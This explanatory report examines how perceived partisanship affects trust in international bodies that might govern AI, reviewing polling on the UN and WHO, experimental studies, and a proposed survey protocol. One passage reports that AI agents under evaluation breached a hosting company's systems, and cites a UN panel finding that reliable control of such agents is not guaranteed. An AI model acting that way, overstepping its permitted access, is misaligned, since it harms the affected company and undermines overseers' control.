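# Perceived partisanship and the legitimacy of international bodies that might govern AI

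## What legitimacy means, and which bodies might govern AI

Governments set up international organizations to deal with problems that cross borders. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates the response to epidemics, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble. Most have no police and cannot raise taxes. They depend on governments to fund them, join them and follow their rules, and democratic governments depend on voters. What voters think of an organization therefore affects what it can do. Their opinions often follow party lines, and many people trust an organization less when they associate it with the other political side.

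Nearly all international bodies devoted to artificial intelligence (AI) date from 2023 or later, and most citizens have probably formed no opinion of them yet. Their founders can still take perceived partisanship into account when choosing the bodies' tasks, members and ways of speaking in public.

### Legitimacy, merit and approval

Popular legitimacy is the belief among citizens that a body exercises its authority appropriately, whatever they think of its latest decision. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) use almost the same definition in *Legitimacy Politics*, a book on how politicians and campaigners shape opinion of international organizations, and trace it to the sociologist Max Weber. Because legitimacy in this sense is a belief, researchers can study it with surveys, usually by asking how much confidence people have in a body.

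Normative legitimacy is whether a body deserves to rule. It depends on things like a proper mandate, fair procedures and accountability to the people the body affects, so surveys can't establish it. A body can have normative legitimacy without popular legitimacy. Dellmuth and Tallberg give the example of the European Union, which meets many democratic standards and has a directly elected parliament, yet they would still see a problem if Europeans had no faith in it. A body with poor procedures can also be widely trusted because hardly anyone has looked at how it works. A founder who cares only about popular legitimacy could therefore raise it through publicity alone, without making the body deserve that trust.

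Popular legitimacy also differs from satisfaction with a particular decision. A person who loses a court case may think the judge got it wrong and still accept that the judge had the right to decide. The political scientist David Easton called lasting support "diffuse support" and support that rises and falls with each decision "specific support". The difference matters most when a body has unwelcome news to deliver, because people stop listening if it has only specific support. In practice the two overlap. Dellmuth and Tallberg count a body's performance, along with its authority, purpose and procedures, among the qualities that affect legitimacy, so a long run of disliked decisions will probably reduce it gradually.

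### Three meanings of "partisan"

In June 2020 Jair Bolsonaro, then president of Brazil, called the WHO a "partisan political organization". The phrase could mean at least three things, each of which would need different evidence to support or refute.

Calling an international body partisan could mean that its staff lean one way, for example that most of its officials or experts vote for or donate to left-wing parties. An investigator could check this with staff surveys or donation records. A lean would not show that the body's work is slanted, since left-leaning and right-leaning epidemiologists may count the same cases and get the same number.

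Calling a body partisan could mean that its aims suit one side, which can be true even if its staff have no party leanings. Dellmuth and Tallberg found that when people learn that an international organization works to combat climate change, those on the left regard it as more legitimate and those on the right as less so. This gap appeared without anyone being misled about what the organization was for.

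Perceived politicization is how far people think political values influence a body's work, whichever side those values favour. For example, a government might get a finding softened, or officials might avoid a topic that would offend a funder. A body can be highly politicized without consistently favouring one side, if it gives way to whichever government complains loudest. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) attacked the first report of the United Nations' expert panel on AI about a week after it came out, arguing that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it, and that the panel had engaged in politics while apparently trying to be neutral. This suggests that careful wording may not be enough to protect a body from accusations of politicization.

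A body's perceived ideological profile is where a person places it on a political scale, such as left to right. Ideological congruence is how close that place is to the person's own position. People may infer the profile from the body's staff or aims, but many know too little about either and rely on elite cues, which are statements by politicians, governments or campaign groups that citizens use to form their view of a body. In five survey experiments with nationally representative samples, Dellmuth and Tallberg found that these cues change opinion, that criticism changes it more than praise, and that the effect is larger for organizations that have faced less public dispute. Most of the AI bodies have faced little public dispute, so they are more exposed to this effect.

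The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Balanced appointments can address complaints about staff, but they do little for a voter who objects to the body's purpose. Neither balanced staff nor a modest purpose will help much if a donor government can rewrite the body's conclusions.

### Why a body without police needs legitimacy

Few international organizations can force anyone to comply with their rules, and Dellmuth and Tallberg point out that legitimacy is a much more efficient way to secure compliance than coercion. A body that lacks legitimacy can lose funding. In 2020, President Donald Trump threatened to withdraw American funding from the WHO, then announced that the United States was ending the relationship. A body can also lose members, as the European Union did after British citizens voted to leave in 2016, or its members may seek a substitute, as when the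 International Criminal Court's falling standing in many African countries led to demands for an African court. Voters may refuse to ratify agreements their governments have signed, as happened with successive EU treaties. Governments may also ignore the body's advice, and Dellmuth and Tallberg attribute part of the patchy implementation of IMF programmes to the Fund's weak legitimacy.

These cases illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence for it. Trump's decision to break with the WHO, for example, does not show that public distrust came first. Citizens, firms and states also have different reasons for doing what an international body asks. The WHO often needs millions of people to change their behaviour. An AI body would mostly need a few governments and companies to change theirs, so public opinion would affect compliance indirectly, through elections, budgets and national laws.

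### The bodies as of December 2026

A body that governs AI could do four kinds of work. It could assess evidence by collecting research on what AI systems do and what risks they carry, and judging how strong that research is. It could set standards, meaning rules or technical norms for developers and governments. It could verify whether a state or firm keeps to a standard or a promise. Or it could enforce standards and promises by penalizing those that break them. The bodies that exist today mostly assess evidence.

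The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has forty expert members, by consensus on 26 August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, plus shorter briefs on subjects it chooses. Its remit excludes military AI. The United Nations says in its published FAQ that the panel has no role in setting rules, enforcing standards or prescribing policy.

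The panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report in July. CADE, a project on digital policy, notes that the first full annual report is still to come. The panel's first brief, released on 21 September, covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents. No UN office reviews or approves such findings. In 2027, the General Assembly will review the wider digital agreement behind the panel and may decide whether to continue the panel's mandate.

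The panel has to satisfy both governments and scientists. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. He argues that institutions that lose this balance lose authority and wither. In the terms above, a panel needs some contact with politics to be useful to governments, but too much raises perceived politicization.

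The **International AI Safety Report** reviews the science on the safety of advanced AI and is older than the UN panel. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, Britain announced the project at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025, and a second edition in February 2026. An international panel advises the chair, but the report places no duty on anyone. Bengio is also one of the UN panel's two co-chairs, so an attack on him as partisan would affect both projects.

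Several governments run public institutes that test AI models. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco to share testing methods and run joint tests. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States had already dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute in June 2025. The network was not created by a treaty and depends on cooperation between its members.

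Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the members, shows how far such institutes can currently go. It can publish blunt warnings and offer its expertise, but companies can decline its help. On 30 November 2026, it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). On the same day, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

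**The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance.** The General Assembly set up the Dialogue in the same resolution as the panel. Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups meet each year for up to two days to discuss AI policy and hear the panel's findings. The United Nations states that the Dialogue is not a regulatory or enforcement body. The first session was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers.

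The Dialogue's next session is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must first consult governments to seek "common understandings" on priorities, which is the closest the Dialogue comes to setting standards. Its agenda covers safe and trustworthy AI, as well as human rights, the UN's development goals and help for poorer countries that lack computing power. Voters in rich countries may well divide over such aims as they do over climate, though the climate experiment cannot show that they will.

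**The US–China dialogue and incident channel.** American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After a summit in Washington that month, the two governments announced a direct line for AI incidents and further talks on risks and benefits, with the next round due by November. The summit itself ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but large disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

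The two governments gave the talks different names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes the White House announcement, which called them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese State Council's announcement, which called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". To an American who follows politics, the White House's name is itself an elite cue.

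**The Manchester Compact.** This is a proposal. Burnham announced it on 30 November 2026, for agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
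- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The third guardrail would be a form of verification, but Burnham did not name the experts or set a penalty for developers that turn them away. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

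| Body | Assesses evidence | Sets standards | Verifies | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Yes | No | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | No | No | No |
| Network of national AI institutes | Yes, through joint tests | Shared testing methods only | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | Discussion only | No | No |
| US–China dialogue and channel | No | No | No | No |
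| Manchester Compact (proposed) | No | Proposed | Proposed | No |

The most that any of these bodies can do to a government or company that ignores it is publish criticism. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, binds companies that sell in the Union, but it is the law of one region and its force comes from the Union's own institutions. A global standard on AI would gain similar force only where a national parliament wrote it into law, and its members would have to defend that vote to their own supporters.

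## How to measure whether a body is seen as partisan

The simplest measure is the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between two parties' supporters, or between liberals and conservatives, on the same question. Between February and May 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asked 45,658 people in 37 countries for their opinion of the United Nations. *Many across 37 countries view the UN favorably* (Fagan and Armeli, 2026) reports that 76% of liberals and 35% of conservatives in the United States had a favourable view, a partisan gap of 41 points.

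A gap like this shows that two groups disagree about a body, but not that either group sees it as partisan. Measuring that requires a separate survey question.

### What the partisan gap measures

Pew found similar gaps in Australia, Canada, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden, Turkey and the United Kingdom. Most of the 37 countries are not on that list, so founders should not assume that the American pattern holds everywhere. The list also changes from year to year. Pew Research Center's *United Nations seen favorably by many across 25 countries* (2025) reports a gap in France but not in Germany or Sweden.

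In 2025, 81% of American liberals and 34% of conservatives viewed the UN favourably, a gap of 47 points. The gap narrowed by six points in a year, mainly because fewer liberals liked the UN. That change may mean little, because chance alone could move the gap by five or six points if each survey reached about 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives.

Longer-running polls are more informative. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research institute, has polled Americans on foreign policy since 1974. Its *Americans Support Working Through the United Nations* (2025) covers a July 2025 poll of 2,148 adults, in which 62% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called strengthening the UN a very important goal for the United States. That 33-point gap was the widest since the series began. But the share of all Americans who gave that answer, 39%, was close to its usual level over fifty years, apart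 from a jump in 2002 and a fall in 2004, so tracking only the average would have missed the split.

A partisan gap also doesn't show which party's views changed. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans' Goals for US Foreign Policy* (2024) put the Democratic figure at 57%, so some of the latest widening probably came from Democrats becoming more favorable toward the UN. Gaps can also reverse. Americans' average trust in scientists has held steady for half a century, but *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* (2026) reports that Republicans were the more trusting party fifty years ago.

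The size of the partisan gap depends heavily on the question asked. A Napolitan News Service (2026) poll of voters found that 73% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans viewed the UN favourably, a smaller gap than Pew found the same spring. The table shows that result alongside those of Pew and the Chicago Council.

| Question about the UN | Date | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives | Gap in points |
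|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable view, by ideology | Spring 2025 | 81% | 34% | 47 |
| Favourable view, by party | Spring 2025 | 77% | 37% | 40 |
| Favourable view, by ideology | Spring 2026 | 76% | 35% | 41 |
| Favourable view, voters by party | Published May 2026 | 73% | 44% | 29 |
| US should decide more within the UN, even if it must compromise | July 2025 | 83% | 44% | 39 |
| Strengthening the UN is a very important goal | July 2025 | 62% | 29% | 33 |
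| US leaders should give UN resolutions a great deal of weight | July 2025 | 47% | 20% | 27 |

The measured partisan gap on the UN can range from 27 to 47 points, depending on the question and on how the pollster sorted people. Questions about performance also give different results from questions about favorability. Only 32% of Americans told Gallup that the UN was doing a good job, although more than half tell Pew that they like the organization. A founder comparing an AI body with the UN should therefore ask the same question about both.

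### Why a gap is weak evidence of perceived partisanship

A Republican can dislike the UN without thinking that it favors Democrats. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs traces the partisan divide to a long-standing disagreement about method, in which Democrats and many independents prefer to tackle global problems with other countries and Republicans prefer to pursue American interests alone. *The Growing Partisan Divide on US Foreign Policy*, by Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues, also lists this choice among the matters on which the parties now disagree. Someone who wants the United States to act alone has a reason to reject even a neutral international body.

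Another of the Council's questions helps to separate opinions of a particular body from opinions of international organizations in general. In the same poll, 86% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans said that taking part in international organizations was an effective way to achieve American goals. A new AI body would probably start with some of this 21-point gap whatever it did, and only the part of its own gap beyond that starting level could reflect opinions of the body itself.

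Party labels also group together people who disagree. Among Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement, 62% opposed working through the UN if it meant compromise, while 63% of other Republicans were in favour. A body could lose the support of the entire MAGA group and keep that of most other Republicans, and the party average would not show the split.

The opposite mistake is to see no gap between left and right and conclude that people regard a body as neutral. Dellmuth, Tallberg and fellow political scientist Matthias Ecker-Ehrhardt began with the World Values Survey, a large international poll, and looked at confidence in six organizations, including the UN, the WHO and the IMF, in 38 countries. In the 38 countries combined, they found no reliable link between left–right position and confidence. But in Japan, Turkey and the United States, people on the left had more confidence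 in the organizations, and in Chile, Indonesia and Ukraine, people on the right did. In Brazil, Germany and Russia there was no link.

The three researchers suspected that people disagree about which side an organization is on, rather than that ideology matters little outside a few countries. Many left-wing critics of the European Union, for example, think it exists to weaken welfare protections, while many right-wing critics think it exists to regulate markets from above. If some conservatives see a body as an ally and others see it as an opponent, their opinions cancel out in the average, even though all of them are judging the body by ideology.

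### Asking people where they place a body

To test this, the researchers surveyed 12,821 people online in late 2022: 3,246 in Brazil, 3,221 in Germany, 3,070 in Indonesia and 3,284 in the United States. They chose these countries because the link between ideology and confidence differed among them. The polling firm used quotas so that each sample matched its country's mix of age and sex.

Respondents placed themselves on a left–right scale from 0 to 10 and on the GAL–TAN scale, which runs from green, alternative and liberal to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. The question defined the GAL end by environmental protection, free and safe migration, and freedom over gender identity and family life, and the TAN end by economic growth, restricted migration, and traditional roles for women and men. Respondents then placed the UN, the WHO, the IMF and the World Bank on the same two scales.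 These answers measure each organization's perceived ideological profile. Respondents also rated their confidence in each organization from 0 to 10.

On average, respondents put the UN and the WHO further towards the left and GAL ends, and the IMF and the World Bank further towards the right and TAN ends. Brazilians and Germans tended to put the two pairs on opposite sides of the scales. Americans put all four organizations on the left and GAL side, while Indonesians put all four on the right and TAN side and distinguished less between them. Because perceptions of the same organization differ by country, its founders have no single worldwide profile to adjust.

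The further right people thought an organization was, the more confidence right-leaning people had in it compared with left-leaning people. This held for all four organizations and on both scales when the researchers controlled for education, household finances, trust in domestic institutions and attitudes to international cooperation. The effect was stronger on the left–right scale than on GAL–TAN, especially for the IMF and the World Bank. The researchers note that their GAL–TAN question left out nationalism, which may have weakened the effect on that scale.

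In separate analyses by country, the pattern held in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but in Indonesia it held only for the UN. Indonesian parties divide more over the role of Islam than over left and right, so the scales may have meant less to respondents there.

The study is also relevant to how broad a body's remit should be. The UN deals with almost everything, whereas the WHO, the IMF and the World Bank each have a particular field. The study found no systematic difference between the UN and the other three, either in where people placed them ideologically or in how much the placement mattered, so a narrow mandate did not keep ideology out of people's judgements. But all four are large, famous organizations with real power, and a small technical panel might attract less attention.

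Survey answers like these don't show which way the causation runs, because people who already distrust the WHO may place it far from themselves for that reason. The researchers therefore added an experiment with vignettes, which are short descriptions, about fictional international organizations. Every respondent read four, about migration, trade, climate change and peace-building, in random order. Each described a problem and a new organization that governments were discussing. In each round, the researchers randomly assigned respondents either to read about the organization's main strategy, worded to sound left, right, GAL or TAN, or to a control group that read nothing about strategy. Everyone then said how much confidence they would have in the new organization.

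The results were uneven:

| Profile in the description | Did it change the link between ideology and confidence, compared with the control group? |
|---|---|
| Right | Yes, in all four fields |
| TAN | Yes, in all four fields |
| Left | No, in none of the four fields |
| GAL | Yes for migration and peace-building, no for climate and trade |

The researchers think that people already assume a new international organization will lean left, so a left-leaning description told them nothing new. Consistent with this, respondents in the control group, who read no description of strategy, had less confidence in the new organization the further they stood to the right or towards TAN. But the researchers inferred the assumption from that pattern, and right-leaning respondents may instead want fewer international organizations of any kind, as the Chicago Council's results suggest for many Republicans.

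On either explanation, founders who say nothing about an AI body's politics cannot assume that people will see it as neutral. The experiment did not cover technology, and people may not connect AI with the left as readily as they do climate. Founders would need to test whether people make that connection for the body in question.

Compared with the control group, the right-leaning descriptions made the slope between ideology and confidence more positive, meaning that confidence among right-leaning people rose relative to confidence among left-leaning people. This can happen because right-leaning people gain confidence, because left-leaning people lose it, or both. The main analysis therefore does not establish that a body could gain confidence among right-leaning people by sounding more conservative.

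### A worked example

A short equation makes the idea precise:

confidence = a + b·ideology + c·profile + d·(ideology × profile)

Here "ideology" is the person's own position from 0 (left) to 10 (right), and "profile" is where that person places the body on the same scale. The letters a, b, c and d are numbers that the analyst estimates from the survey. Collecting the terms that contain ideology gives the effect of moving a person one point to the right:

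effect of ideology = b + d·profile

If d is zero, ideology has the same effect no matter how people see the body. If d is positive, the effect shifts in favour of right-leaning people as the body appears further right.

The following values are invented for illustration: a = 6.75, b = −0.35, c = −0.35 and d = 0.07. For a body that people place at 3, the effect of ideology is −0.35 + 0.07 × 3 = −0.14, so each step to the right in a respondent's own ideology lowers confidence by 0.14 points. The effect is zero for a body placed at 5 and +0.14 for a body placed at 7.

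| Where people place the body | Effect of one step to the right | Confidence of a person at 2 | Confidence of a person at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.14 | 5.42 | 4.58 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 7 | +0.14 | 4.58 | 5.42 |

Suppose half the population places the body at 3 and the other half at 7, regardless of their own politics. An analyst who leaves out the profile question will find that ideology has no average effect, because −0.14 and +0.14 cancel out. That could explain the weak results from the World Values Survey.

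The table also shows a drawback of "balancing" a body. Moving its perceived profile from 3 to 5 raises the confidence of the person at 8 by 0.42 and lowers that of the person at 2 by the same amount. With these values, the change shifts confidence from one side to the other without increasing the total.

Another weakness of the equation is that it gives more weight to being on the same side than to being close. A person at 4 would have confidence of 5.07 in a body at 4, a perfect match, but 5.35 in a body at 0. Few moderate left-leaning voters would prefer a far-left body to one that shares their views. Since ideological congruence means closeness, an analyst should also fit a version that uses the distance between the two positions and see which describes the answers better.

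### Asking how far politics affects a body's work

A person can place a body in the political centre and still think politics influences everything it does, so a survey needs a separate question about perceived politicization. Clark, Isch and colleagues (2023) tested this perception in six studies with 5,925 American adults, reported in *Politicization Undermines Trust in Institutions, Even Among the Ideologically Aligned Public*. They posted the paper as a preprint in September 2023, and no journal version seems to have followed.

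In the opening study, 621 people each rated 20 of 40 institutions, ranging from Congress to librarians. They estimated the mix of liberals and conservatives working at each one, from 0 (nearly all liberals) to 100 (nearly all conservatives). They also rated how much political values affected each institution's work and how trustworthy it was, both from 1 to 6.

| Institution | Perceived make-up of staff (0 = liberal, 100 = conservative) | Perceived politicization (1–6) | Trust (1–6) |
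|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | 48 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| United Nations | 38 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| WHO | 33 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Scientists | 37 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Firefighters | 61 | 2.0 | 4.9 |

Respondents rated the UN the third most politicized of the 40 institutions, behind Congress and the Supreme Court. They thought the WHO's staff leaned slightly further left than the UN's, yet they rated the WHO as less politicized and trusted it more. They saw Congress's staff as almost perfectly balanced, but Congress was among the least trusted institutions. Across the 40 institutions, politicization and trust had a very strong correlation of −0.76, while the correlation between staff make-up and trust was too weak to distinguish from zero.

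For 34 of the 40 institutions, Clark and colleagues found that individuals trusted the institution more when its staff seemed to share their politics. For 32 of the 40, individuals who saw the institution as more politicized trusted it less, and the two effects were about the same size. Perceived politicization also tended to go with lower trust among people who shared the institution's politics, though less strongly than among people who did not.

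These are correlations, and the order of the questions may have inflated them, because respondents rated every institution's politics before its trustworthiness and so had politics fresh in their minds when they rated trust. As with placement, distrust may also lead people to call an institution political. Experiments can avoid both problems, and the researchers ran several.

In two experiments, with 1,211 and 1,806 participants, researchers tried to change how political real organizations appeared. People read, for instance, that 82% of professors were on the left. Some then read that the professors' association had taken steps to keep politics out of its work, and others read that it thought the shared outlook helped. The earlier experiment included the WHO among the organizations. Neither kind of statement did much to change how politicized people thought the organizations were. The researchers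 suggest that people already had firm views of them.

The next experiment used an invented group, Get Outdoors: Park Rangers of America, so that participants would have no prior opinion of it. Of the 603 participants, some read only a description of the group's educational work. Others also read that it had endorsed Joe Biden or Donald Trump for president in 2020. Average trust in the group, on a scale from 1 to 6, was 4.61 without an endorsement, 3.89 after the Biden endorsement and 2.73 after the Trump endorsement. Trust in park rangers in general also fell, from 4.58 to 3.93, after the Trump endorsement. The fall to 4.35 after the Biden endorsement was too small to be certain.

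Trump supporters trusted the group less after it endorsed Trump, and Biden supporters trusted it less after it endorsed Biden, although both lost more trust when it endorsed the other candidate. The extended data for *Politicization Undermines Trust in Institutions, Even Among the Ideologically Aligned Public* imply that the Trump endorsement failed to reduce trust only among people about two standard deviations to the right of the average participant, close to the end of the scale. The paper also describes a vote on which organization should receive a $100 donation, but the reported percentages for the Trump condition add up to about 111, so the trust ratings are more reliable evidence.

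A survey of 878 people about 30 academic disciplines also showed that disciplines seen as more politicized were trusted less, with a correlation of −0.88. Computer science was among the least politicized, at 2.4 out of 6, and political science was near the top, at 4.4. An expert panel on AI might benefit from the reputation of computer science, at least while its members talk about computing. But the survey predates the recent political fights over AI, so that reputation may have changed.

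The last experiment, with 806 participants, tried to raise trust as well as lower it. It used an invented society of economists. Depending on the version, the main speaker at the society's annual conference was a former Democratic governor, a former Republican governor or the head of a group promoting political neutrality. In the partisan versions, the governor urged the economists to support the governor's party's policies in their research. In the neutral version, the society also announced funded measures to keep politicians and lobbyists away from its research and make its review panels politically representative.

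| Version | Trust in the society (1–6) |
|---|---|
| No political information | 4.03 |
| Democratic speaker | 3.41 |
| Republican speaker | 3.26 |
| Neutrality programme | 4.17 |

Both partisan versions lowered trust. The neutrality programme made the society seem less political, but the rise in trust, from 4.03 to 4.17, was too small to count as an effect. The regression results suggest that liberals received the programme slightly better than conservatives did, though the difference was smaller than the researchers had decided to interpret. If it is real, a promise of neutrality may do less to persuade conservatives, the people a left-leaning body most needs to win over.

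### Balancing a body or keeping politics out of it

The two lines of research seem to imply different advice for founders. If congruence drives confidence, founders should try to balance the body so that people on each side see members like themselves. *Representation in Science and Trust in Scientists in the USA* (2025) offers some support for this, finding that members of less trusting groups have more trust in scientists who share their characteristics, though it concerns characteristics like sex rather than ideology. If confidence depends on how politicized the body seems, founders should keep politics out of its work. Appointing members by party could then backfire by signaling to everyone that politics matters.

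The studies contradict each other less than this suggests, because they measured different things. Ecker-Ehrhardt's team asked where an organization as a whole stood politically, but not how politicized it was. Clark's team asked about the politics of an institution's staff, which is only one thing that might give the institution a political profile. Someone who puts the UN at the far left of a scale probably also thinks that politics affects its work, so the two questions may partly measure the same thing.

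The experiments also tested different kinds of politics. The invented organizations in the four-country survey had strategies that suited one side, like those of an environmental agency. The park rangers endorsed a candidate, which had nothing to do with their job. People may accept that a body's purpose suits some voters more than others and still object when it takes part in an election. If so, a founder can do little about how people of different politics react to the body's purpose, but can prevent partisan acts.

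Taking sides does not always reduce trust equally on both sides. Before the 2020 and 2024 elections, several scientific journals backed the Democratic candidate or opposed the Republican one. *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* (2026) reports three experiments with 6,281 participants, in which trust fell especially among moderates and conservatives. This fits the evidence on congruence better than the idea that everyone dislikes politicization equally.

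Avoiding political acts is a safer priority for an AI body than seeking political balance. In Clark's experiments, political acts reduced trust on both sides and almost nothing restored it, so a reputation for neutrality is probably easier to keep than to recover. Congruence still matters, and the evidence for it comes from four countries, while Clark's comes only from the United States. Balance helps most where it corrects a false impression, such as conservatives' mistaken belief that a panel has no conservative members.

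### A short survey protocol

A survey of about fifteen minutes can show a founder how people see a proposed body. A sensible target is about 3,000 respondents per country, as in the four-country survey, because the effect of congruence is harder to detect than a simple gap.

1. Ask respondents to place themselves on the left–right and GAL–TAN scales, and ask which party they support, before any question names the body.
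2. Ask whether they have heard of the body. Give everyone the same neutral sentence about what it does.
3. Ask for confidence in the body from 0 to 10. Ask the same about the UN and one other familiar organization, and ask whether their country should work through international organizations at all.
4. Ask them to place the body on the scales from step 1, with "don't know" as an answer.
5. Ask how far political values affect the body's work, from 1 to 6, and then which side they favour, if either.
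6. Estimate the equation above separately for each country, with perceived politicization as an extra term. The number d then measures congruence, and the new term measures politicization among people with the same ideology and the same view of the body's profile.
7. Repeat the survey, with identical wording, after the body's first controversial report.

Respondents state their confidence in the body before they answer questions on politics, so that those questions cannot influence it. The questions in step 3 on other organizations and international cooperation show how much of a partisan gap is specific to the new body and how much applies to international bodies in general.

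The biggest problem in measuring views of AI bodies is that people don't know them. Few have heard of the UN scientific panel on AI, so a respondent who places it on a scale may be placing the UN instead. Researchers can split the sample so that half read about "a UN panel of scientists" and half about "an international panel of scientists". The difference between the two halves' answers is the effect of the UN's name. The same method would show how much answers change when the talks between Washington and Beijing are called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" rather than an "AI dialogue".

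People who give no answer can distort the results. In India, 41% offered Pew no opinion of the UN in 2026. In Turkey, people on the right were less likely to answer the question in 2025, so the gap between left and right there may look larger or smaller than it is. An analyst should publish the share of "don't know" answers for each political group and treat a high share as a finding, since it means many people have not made up their minds.

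Comparing left-right gaps between countries needs particular care because surveys may word the ideology scale differently. For a report on views of Russia and NATO, Pew Research Center (2024) used a scale from "Extreme left" to "Extreme right" in most countries, but from "Left" to "Right" in Australia. People may avoid a label with "extreme" in it, which would change who counts as left or right and so change the gap. Identical wording doesn't solve the problem in countries such as Indonesia, where people don't usually think about politics in terms of left and right. Surveys there should add a scale that fits local divisions, such as secular to religious.

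Survey results can also depend on whether people answer by telephone or online. In the notes to its results on the UN, Pew Research Center (2024) warns against careless comparison of the two, because some questions produce clearly different results. Comparing a new online poll of an AI body with an old telephone poll of the UN could therefore mislead the body's founders.

Analysts of survey experiments may also be tempted to drop respondents who can't remember what they read. Clark's team did this in one study, but only in the groups that had read a definite statement, so those groups ended up with more attentive people than the control group. The four-country survey's researchers also dropped such respondents, but when they repeated the analysis with everyone included, the results changed only marginally. Analysts should report both versions and should not rely on a result that appears only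 after dropping people.

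## How trust in the World Health Organization split by party during COVID-19

No survey seems to have asked Americans to place the WHO on a political scale before the COVID-19 pandemic, so nobody can say how far its perceived ideology shifted. But pollsters asked about trust, favourability and performance often enough to show roughly when the parties diverged. Researchers can also compare opinion before and after President Donald Trump's attacks on the organization in 2020, since the exact dates are known.

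### Opinion before the attacks

In 2017, interviewers for the World Values Survey (2024) asked 2,596 Americans how much confidence they had in the WHO. About 13% had a great deal, 41% had quite a lot, 34% had not very much and 10% had none. These percentages come from raw counts that aren't broken down by party. However, the 38-country analysis described earlier used the same survey and found a left–right divide in the United States, so some political divide probably existed before the pandemic.

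*Why public trust in the WHO matters* (Singh, 2020) found that 77% of Americans in early March 2020 trusted the WHO to manage the response to international outbreaks, and that it ranked above every other institution in the study, including the military.

The best baseline by party comes from KFF (2020), an American health research organization that polled adults from 25 to 30 March. KFF asked how much they trusted various sources to provide reliable information on the coronavirus. The table shows the share who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount".

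| Source | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | 86% | 81% | 90% |
| Anthony Fauci, government scientist | 80% | 76% | 77% |
| WHO | 82% | 70% | 57% |
| President Trump | 12% | 47% | 89% |

Most Republicans still trusted the WHO, but the share who did was already 25 points lower than among Democrats. By contrast, Republicans trusted the CDC, the American national health agency, slightly more than Democrats did.

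KFF finished polling a week before Trump's best-known early attack on the WHO, so that attack cannot explain the 25-point gap between the parties in March. Milder criticism may have reached some respondents sooner. Another likely cause is that the parties disagree about international organizations in general, by 21 points in the Chicago Council's 2025 poll. The two polls asked different questions in different years, so one gap cannot be subtracted from the other, but their similar size suggests that much of the March gap had little to do with the WHO's own conduct.

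### The attacks of April and May 2020

On 7 April 2020, Trump said the WHO "really blew it" and called it "very China centric". King and Lugg (2023) write in *Politicising pandemics*, a study of American media coverage of the WHO, that Trump repeatedly tried to shift attention and blame to the organization as deaths and public concern grew. In mid-April he ordered a halt to American funding, and on 29 May he announced that the United States would end its relationship with the WHO.

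The United States gave the WHO about $893 million in 2018 and 2019, roughly 20% of its approved budget and more than any other donor (Moncus and Connaughton, 2020, *Americans’ views on World Health Organization split along partisan lines*).

Pew Research Center surveyed 10,957 people between 29 April and 5 May 2020, before the withdrawal announcement, so the answers reflect the funding halt but not the announcement. The article reporting the results came out in June. Among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, 62% said the WHO had done at least a good job of dealing with the outbreak, compared with 28% of Republicans and people who lean Republican.

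In the same survey, 59% of respondents said they trusted coronavirus information from the WHO, ranging from 86% of liberal Democrats to 27% of conservative Republicans. When KFF asked a similar question a month earlier, 70% said they did. Trust may have fallen over the weeks of the funding halt, though the two organizations used different samples and wording.

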